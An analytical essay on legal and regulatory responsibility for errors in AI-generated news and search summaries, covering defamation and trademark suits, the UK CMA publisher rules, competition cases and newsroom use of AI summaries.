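| Walters v. OpenAI | A lawsuit accuses him of embezzlement | Invention: the model hadn't opened the document | OpenAI won, May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | Sexual assault and other crimes | Apparently invention | Dismissal refused, July 2026 |

A distortion of a source should usually be easier to prove than an invention, because the plaintiff can compare the summary with the page. It also suggests a precaution the vendor could have taken, which matters for negligence. An invention has no source to compare, though the missing source is sometimes a warning sign. ChatGPT's output had already included a statement that it couldn't open the document, so software could have stopped the summary at that point.

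Proving what the product displayed can be difficult in either case. Google may generate a different overview each time someone runs the same search. The Munich publishers had emails with the overviews attached and a printout of a results page. Someone who discovers a false claim about themselves should probably save it before complaining, because the vendor may remove it in response. They may also need to show that other people saw it, but only the vendor is likely to have complete records.

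### Do disclaimers work?

Warnings helped OpenAI in Georgia, but Google's argument that people know not to trust AI failed in Munich. The readers were in very different positions. Riehl had the real complaint and had just seen a ChatGPT message saying it couldn't open the link, whereas someone who asks Google whether a shop is a scam doesn't already know the answer.

The form of the warning may also matter. The Munich overviews carried the label "Overview with AI" and a menu with further information, but nothing in the text cast doubt on the accusation. A prominent line such as "This may confuse companies with similar names" would have given Google a better argument. A general notice that AI can make mistakes would help less, and experts cited by heise think such notices aren't enough if a vendor spreads false information systematically.

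Courts should be careful not to let AI labels reduce a vendor's liability too much. In the car-crash experiment described earlier, telling readers that an AI had written the summary gave them little or no protection from its error. If a standard warning removed liability, vendors would have less reason to fix their summaries.

### The vendors' case

A high overall accuracy rate is a poor defence to a lawsuit over one false sentence. A newspaper can't excuse a false accusation of fraud by showing that the rest of the page is correct. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes Google as saying that the "overwhelming majority" of its overviews provide accurate information, and even critics' audits find that most of their claims have support. That record is a stronger defence in the United States, where it could help to show reasonable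 care. No company can prevent every error, and the Georgia court was right that a mistake doesn't by itself prove negligence.

Google's next point, that overviews link to their sources, has more merit than the Munich court allowed. Links let careful readers find some mistakes. Courts should give vendors some credit for including them, even though links don't undo the harm to someone whose customers never click them.

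The vendors' best argument is probably that they should only have to correct an error once they have been told about it. Nobody can anticipate every confusion between two companies with similar names, but a complaint identifies the exact problem. In the Munich case, Google's later overviews explained the difference between the businesses. The court replied that the system might generate the old claim again. That is a sound objection, but it applies to any system that writes new text for each search. A vendor could address it by recording claims it has found to be false and checking new overviews about the same company against them. Google would have been in a stronger position if it had acted on the first complaint.

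Vendors also warn that strict liability could remove a useful service. At the hearing, Google argued that liability would make AI in search impossible, but LG München I noted that Google offered no evidence for this. The court also answered that people can use the internet without overviews. This answer is weaker, because losing a service can matter even if people can manage without it, as they could without dictionaries or maps.

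A partial withdrawal seems more likely than a complete one. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that answer engines will stop naming businesses whose identity is ambiguous. That would protect some companies from false accusations, but it could also make small firms with common names harder to find. It might also keep true warnings about scams out of overviews, since omitting an accusation would often be cheaper for a vendor than proving it.

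Vendors could reduce the cost of checking by checking only claims that could damage a reputation. On the assumptions used earlier, checking every claim in Google's overviews with a small checker would cost roughly $740 million a year. If one claim in 100 (an invented figure) accused a named person or company of something, checking only those would cost about $7 million, plus the cost of finding them. This would catch accusations missing from the sources, but it would miss a false accusation that the model had copied accurately from a review, and the Munich court held Google responsible for that too.

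Apple's model summarizes messages on the phone, so Apple normally sees neither the message nor the summary. None of these courts had to consider that problem, and the Munich court relied on Google's ability to compare an overview with its sources. Apple could build a check into the phone, but it couldn't review the text after a complaint unless the user sent it in. A court might still treat the summary as Apple's, because Apple designed the system and put the text on the screen. Or it might follow the Berlin reasoning and decide that Apple only provides a format for other people's messages.

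### Harms that defamation law doesn't reach

Many wrong summaries defame nobody because they don't damage anyone's reputation. Examples include the false alert that Luke Littler had won the darts championship and ChatGPT's outdated answer about the pope.

Defamation law also doesn't cover some errors about named people. American courts generally excuse an inaccuracy if the damaging core of the statement is true. "Netanyahu arrested" was false, but there was a warrant for his arrest, which is serious enough that the difference might not support a claim. As a public figure, Netanyahu would also have to prove actual malice. Statements about large groups are usually too general for any one member to sue over, so defamation law offers little help against the stereotypes that AI Forensics found in Apple's summaries.

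Omissions are even harder to sue over. A health overview can leave out an essential warning without making a false statement about anyone, so a patient who followed it and was harmed would have to bring another kind of claim, such as negligence or product liability, and prove that the overview caused the injury. Someone who misses a ferry because of a bad summary has usually lost too little to justify going to court, even if thousands of other people missed it too.

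## What publishers can demand and what they answer for

A publisher whose name appears on a false summary usually can't sue for defamation, because the false claim is about someone else. In the alert that carried the BBC's name, for example, the false claim was about Luigi Mangione. The harm to the publisher is that readers may think it made the claim. Some readers blame the news provider even when they know an AI wrote the summary.

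Publishers also have a commercial complaint: summaries keep readers away from their sites. Even an accurate overview, which does no harm to a publisher's reputation, gives people less reason to open the article. Paying publishers for lost clicks would not by itself stop summaries from attributing false claims to them. Most of the recent rulings and rules deal with traffic and bargaining power, so they do little about errors.

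### Asking for a correction

A complaint is the simplest remedy. The publisher needs a copy of the false summary and its own original text, and then has to hope that the vendor acts. The best-known success is the BBC's complaint to Apple, which switched off summaries for all news apps about five weeks later. But the BBC can broadcast its complaint to the whole country, which the Munich publishers couldn't do. A week after they complained to Google, a search still returned similar accusations.

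Correcting a summary is also harder than correcting an article. When an editor fixes an online article, everyone who opens it afterwards sees the new version. But Google's software may write a new overview for the next search, and a summarized alert exists only on the phone that generated it. A useful correction therefore has to change future summaries.

Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* is a guide for site owners on how the company chooses links and checks its answers, and on what to do about misattributed content. Google also advises them to fix factual errors on their pages so that AI answers represent those pages accurately. That is good advice if the page is wrong, but it wouldn't have prevented the overview's mistake about Yo-Yo Ma, because the page was right.

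### Suing over invented articles

American publishers have also sued under the Lanham Act, the main federal trademark law, over text that a model invented and presented as theirs. A publisher has to show that it owns the name attached to the text, that the vendor used the name commercially, and that readers would probably think the publisher wrote or approved the text. It doesn't have to show that the text says something false about it, as it would in a defamation case.

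The *New York Post* and Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, sued Perplexity in October 2024. Most of the case is about copyright, but the publishers also make a trademark claim, alleging that Perplexity credited them with text they never published. In August 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case or move it to another court. That decision was about whether a New York court could hear the case and did not address the merits of the trademark claim.

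A group of publishers including Advance Local Media and the *Guardian* brought a similar claim against Cohere, a Canadian AI company, in February 2025. In one of their examples, Cohere's model produced a supposed *Guardian* article about survivors of the 2023 attack on the Nova music festival in Israel, but mixed in details of a 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia. In November 2025 the judge allowed the trademark claims to go ahead. No court had decided either case on its merits by the end of 2025.

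Trademark claims should work best against articles the AI made up entirely. If a chatbot invents an article about the ferry company going bankrupt and attributes it to the *Northport Courier*, it has put the paper's name on something the paper had no part in. If it instead turns the *Courier*'s real story into "all ferries to stop", the vendor can reply that it used the name only to identify its source, which trademark law generally allows.

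Labels would also help the vendor, because someone who sees "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" under an alert is less likely to think the newspaper wrote it. A vendor can therefore reduce its trademark risk without making its summaries more accurate. In Germany a publisher's trademark claim might fail even without a label, given the Berlin ruling against the perfume company.

### Withdrawing content

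Publishers can also try to stop a vendor from using their work. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* points out that publishers have had such controls for years, including robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to skip. But the older controls don't suit overviews well. Blocking Google's search crawler also damages a site's place in the ordinary results. Google-Extended, a newer control, covers the training of Gemini models but doesn't keep pages out of overviews.

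In 2026 Google began testing a control that lets websites opt out of its AI search features alone. Sites that opt out get no traffic or impressions from those features, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. Stan (2026) reported in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that Google would offer the control worldwide.

Publishers can't easily tell how much traffic they would lose by opting out. On 1 December 2026, Google started showing site owners how many clicks they get from its AI features. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, suggests adding up those clicks before deciding. The total is the traffic at risk, but the site would lose less than that, because some of those readers would arrive through ordinary results instead. On the sites he checked, AI features brought a noticeable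 minority of clicks from web search.

Sites that opt out may also disappear from Top Stories, a row of headlines that can appear inside an overview on a news topic. A search consultant quoted in Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* thinks this will probably happen, but Google hasn't confirmed it.

Opting out is limited mainly because Google can still answer the question from other pages. If the *Courier* withdraws its ferry story, the next best page may be a travel blog that says "Skerry Island ferries cancelled next week". An overview could summarize the blog accurately and still leave people thinking that no boats will run in the morning. The *Courier*'s readers would then be worse off, and although its name would be better protected, the blog might still credit the *Courier* and the overview might repeat the credit.

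In Suzgun and colleagues' test of news assistants, GPT-5 correctly answered most questions based on BBC articles but almost never cited the BBC.

A site that withdraws from overviews also regains few of the clicks it lost to them, because the overview usually stays on the page. If most good publishers withdrew together, Google would have to show fewer overviews or worse ones. But each publisher has a reason to stay if its rivals leave.

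### The British rules

In the UK, Google now has a legal duty to let publishers opt out. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the competition regulator, decided in October 2025 that Google has "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA set rules for how the company behaves. The CMA imposed the first on 3 June 2026, in its *Publisher CR Notice* ("CR" means "conduct requirement").

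A publisher here is anyone who makes content available on the web. Publishers anywhere in the world can use the controls, but Google's duties cover only the AI answers it shows to people in the UK. Google must not rank a site lower in ordinary results for opting out, or bypass the opt-out by, for example, paying someone else to crawl the site. It can still collect the same text from open datasets if their compilers obtained it legally.

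Most of the rules came into force on 3 December 2026. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from AI answers. The requirement lasts until October 2030 unless the CMA changes it. It is far too early to tell whether the rules work.

They set no standard for how accurate a summary has to be:

| Subject | What Google has to do | What the rules don't require |
|---|---|---|
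| Withdrawal | Let publishers withhold content from AI answers and from training | Removing content that a model has already learned from |
| Attribution | Take reasonable steps to credit content clearly and accurately, with a clear way to reach it | A minimum number or size of links |
| Accuracy | Explain how it ensures and measures factuality, and how it handles mistakes | A maximum error rate, or publishing the rate it measures |
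| Complaints | Explain how publishers can find or report wrong attribution | A dedicated complaints process or a deadline for corrections |

The word "accurately" in the attribution duty may not fill the gap, because it applies to the credit and not obviously to the claim. If an overview credits the *Courier* with a story from the *Skerry Gazette*, the attribution is plainly wrong. If it links to the right *Courier* article but misreports it, Google could argue that the attribution was accurate and only the summary was wrong. A publisher could answer that crediting it with something it didn't say can never be accurate. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* don't settle this, though the CMA accepts in them that AI search features "cannot always be completely accurate".

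The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking a conduct requirement. But a single false overview wouldn't break this one if Google had taken reasonable steps on attribution and published the required explanations.

#### Why the CMA stopped short

The draft rules went further and would have required Google to ensure and measure the factuality of its AI answers. The accompanying notes mentioned factuality metrics. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains why the final version dropped the metrics. Google had objected that they would reveal sensitive information to rivals and be of no use to publishers. The CMA agreed that publishing figures for Google alone could put it at an unfair disadvantage, since nobody could compare them with other companies' figures. The CMA also had no evidence that Google's answers were less accurate than those of similar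 services.

This argument about competition is reasonable, but a newspaper deciding whether to let Google summarize its articles needs to know how often Google gets them wrong, not whether a rival search engine is worse. Google already gives each site private figures on clicks, and it could report an estimated error rate the same way, without publishing anything a competitor could use in an advertisement. Checking a sample of a few hundred claims per large publisher would give a rough figure.

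Some publishers also asked for a formal way to request corrections when Google misattributes their content. The CMA refused, saying Google might face complaints from a significant share of the billions of websites in its index. That seems too pessimistic. If Google indexes 3 billion sites and one in 100,000 complains each year (both invented figures), it would receive 30,000 complaints a year, or about 80 a day. Google has already handled copyright requests covering billions of web addresses, though software can process many of those, while a person may need to read a disputed summary.

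Instead, the CMA is relying on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on overviews, along with the opt-out. Google argues that the threat of losing content gives it "every incentive" to fix systematic errors. This argument has some merit, especially for large publishers whose absence users would notice. But several respondents told the CMA that publishers may feel unable to leave because overviews are so prominent. If so, the threat of their leaving won't put much pressure on Google.

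The CMA's monitoring plans have a similar weakness. The CMA may judge compliance with the attribution duty by how many links overviews contain and by evidence of users' trust. Neither measures whether the linked pages support the claims, and in the Northwestern audit of health searches they often didn't. More prominent links could even raise users' trust without any change to the summaries.

### Competition cases

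In December 2025, the European Commission opened a competition investigation into how Google uses content from publishers and YouTube for AI. The CMA was still monitoring the investigation in June 2026, and the Commission doesn't appear to have announced a decision since. Like the British rules, the investigation could give publishers more control or better terms without making summaries more accurate.

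American publishers have sued Google under competition law and lost. Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, and the education company Chegg claimed that overviews had cut their traffic and revenue, and that Google forced them to accept overviews in order to appear in search. At the end of September 2026, Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both suits. He found that the companies had shown only an expectation that Google would send them visitors in exchange for free content. "But an expectation is not an agreement", he wrote (quoted in Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*). In March, a federal court had dismissed a similar case by the newspaper companies Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers.

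These cases were about traffic and competition, so Mehta didn't have to decide whether overviews misreport anyone's articles. Penske could have lost as many visitors, or more, to an accurate overview. The ruling therefore doesn't affect the trademark claims against other vendors. Mehta had some sympathy for publishers but thought Congress or regulators might be better placed to help them.

### Licensing deals

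Rao cites a report by The Information that the ruling leaves publishers with few options beyond licensing deals, in which Google would pay to show their content in AI answers. The British rules allow such deals, and the CMA hopes the opt-out will help publishers get better ones.

In principle, a contract could do what the CMA decided not to. It could require the vendor to correct a reported error within a day, copy quotations exactly, use the publisher's name only beside a link to its article, and allow an outside auditor to test a sample of summaries each month. The publisher could claim for breach of contract without proving that readers were confused or that anyone's reputation had suffered.

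Most of these contracts are confidential, so it is hard to know how many contain such terms. When OpenAI announced its deal with the German publisher Axel Springer in 2023, it promised attribution and links to full articles, neither of which guarantees accuracy. Partnerships also don't fix the software. Perplexity linked to copies of *Texas Tribune* articles despite having a partnership with the paper. Only publishers whose content a vendor badly wants can demand strict terms, which leaves out most local papers.

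### When newsrooms write the summaries

Publishers also use AI to write summaries, and make some of the same mistakes. Bloomberg began putting AI-written bullet points at the top of its articles in January 2025. By the end of March it had corrected at least three dozen of these summaries, *The New York Times* reported. An article about Donald Trump's car tariffs was accurate, but its summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. Bloomberg, which publishes thousands of stories a day, replied that 99% of its AI summaries met its editorial standards and that its journalists could remove any that didn't.

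*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a list of newsroom mishaps kept by the trade publication Press Gazette, reports that *The New York Times* later misquoted Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader. The paper had presented an AI-generated summary of his views as his own words. As with Perplexity's misquotation of Sharon Graham, a search for the exact words could have caught the error.

The *Daily Beast* tried using AI for its "cheats", 150-word summaries of news stories. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, reports that an error got through despite the experiment's safeguards. Cases like these show that having editors nearby isn't enough if nobody compares the summary with the article, though they can't establish how often newsrooms' summaries are wrong.

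Responsibility is much clearer when a newsroom publishes an AI summary itself than with an overview or an alert. The newsroom chose the tool, had the source article and could have read the summary before publishing it. Because the summary appears under the newsroom's name, readers know where to complain, and the newsroom can put a correction on the same page. Blaming the software, like blaming a careless intern, might explain how the error happened, but the newsroom would still have to correct it.

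*Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google's guidance now tells website owners to check AI-generated content by hand before publishing it, including titles and image descriptions. Google can't do the same for its own overviews, because nobody could read them all before they appear. Instead, it warns users that overviews make mistakes and that they should check important information elsewhere. Google does publish on a larger scale than those sites, but it chose to, and a newspaper that published more AI summaries than its editors could read wouldn't have a good excuse for the errors.

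### Dividing the responsibility

Vendors and publishers disagree about how much difference the controls make. Google says publishers can decide how their content appears and can leave if they don't like the results. The News Media Association, which represents British newspapers, told the CMA that publishers have to let Google crawl their sites if they want people to find them, and that Google exploits this dependence. The new opt-out weakens the newspapers' argument because a site can now stay in the ordinary results without appearing in overviews, but a site that opts out may still lose readers.

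Even if publishers could freely choose whether to have their work summarized, they wouldn't be responsible for a vendor's errors. Someone who gives an interview agrees to be quoted, but not misquoted. Similarly, a newspaper that lets Google summarize its articles accepts that some readers won't click, but doesn't agree to let Google attribute false claims to it. The argument that publishers are responsible because they control whether they're summarized also doesn't fit phone alerts well, because Apple lets the phone's owner choose which apps to summarize.

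It seems fairer to assign responsibility according to where the error arose. If a summary accurately repeats an error in the article, the publisher should correct the article. The vendor may still owe something to a person the summary harms, as the Munich court held, but it hasn't wronged the publisher. If the summary misstates a correct article, the vendor should answer for that, even if the publisher could have opted out.

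Some errors have two causes. A headline may exaggerate a story that the article tells accurately, and a model that sees only the headline will repeat the exaggeration. The publisher deserves most of the blame, because it wrote the headline to stand alone. Responsibility is harder to assign after a correction. If the *Courier* reports the wrong ferry times at 8 a.m. and fixes them at 9, an overview may still give the old times at noon. The *Courier* made the mistake, but by then only Google can stop it from spreading. A contract or a conduct requirement could sensibly set how long a vendor has to pick up a correction, but the CMA's rules don't include a time limit.
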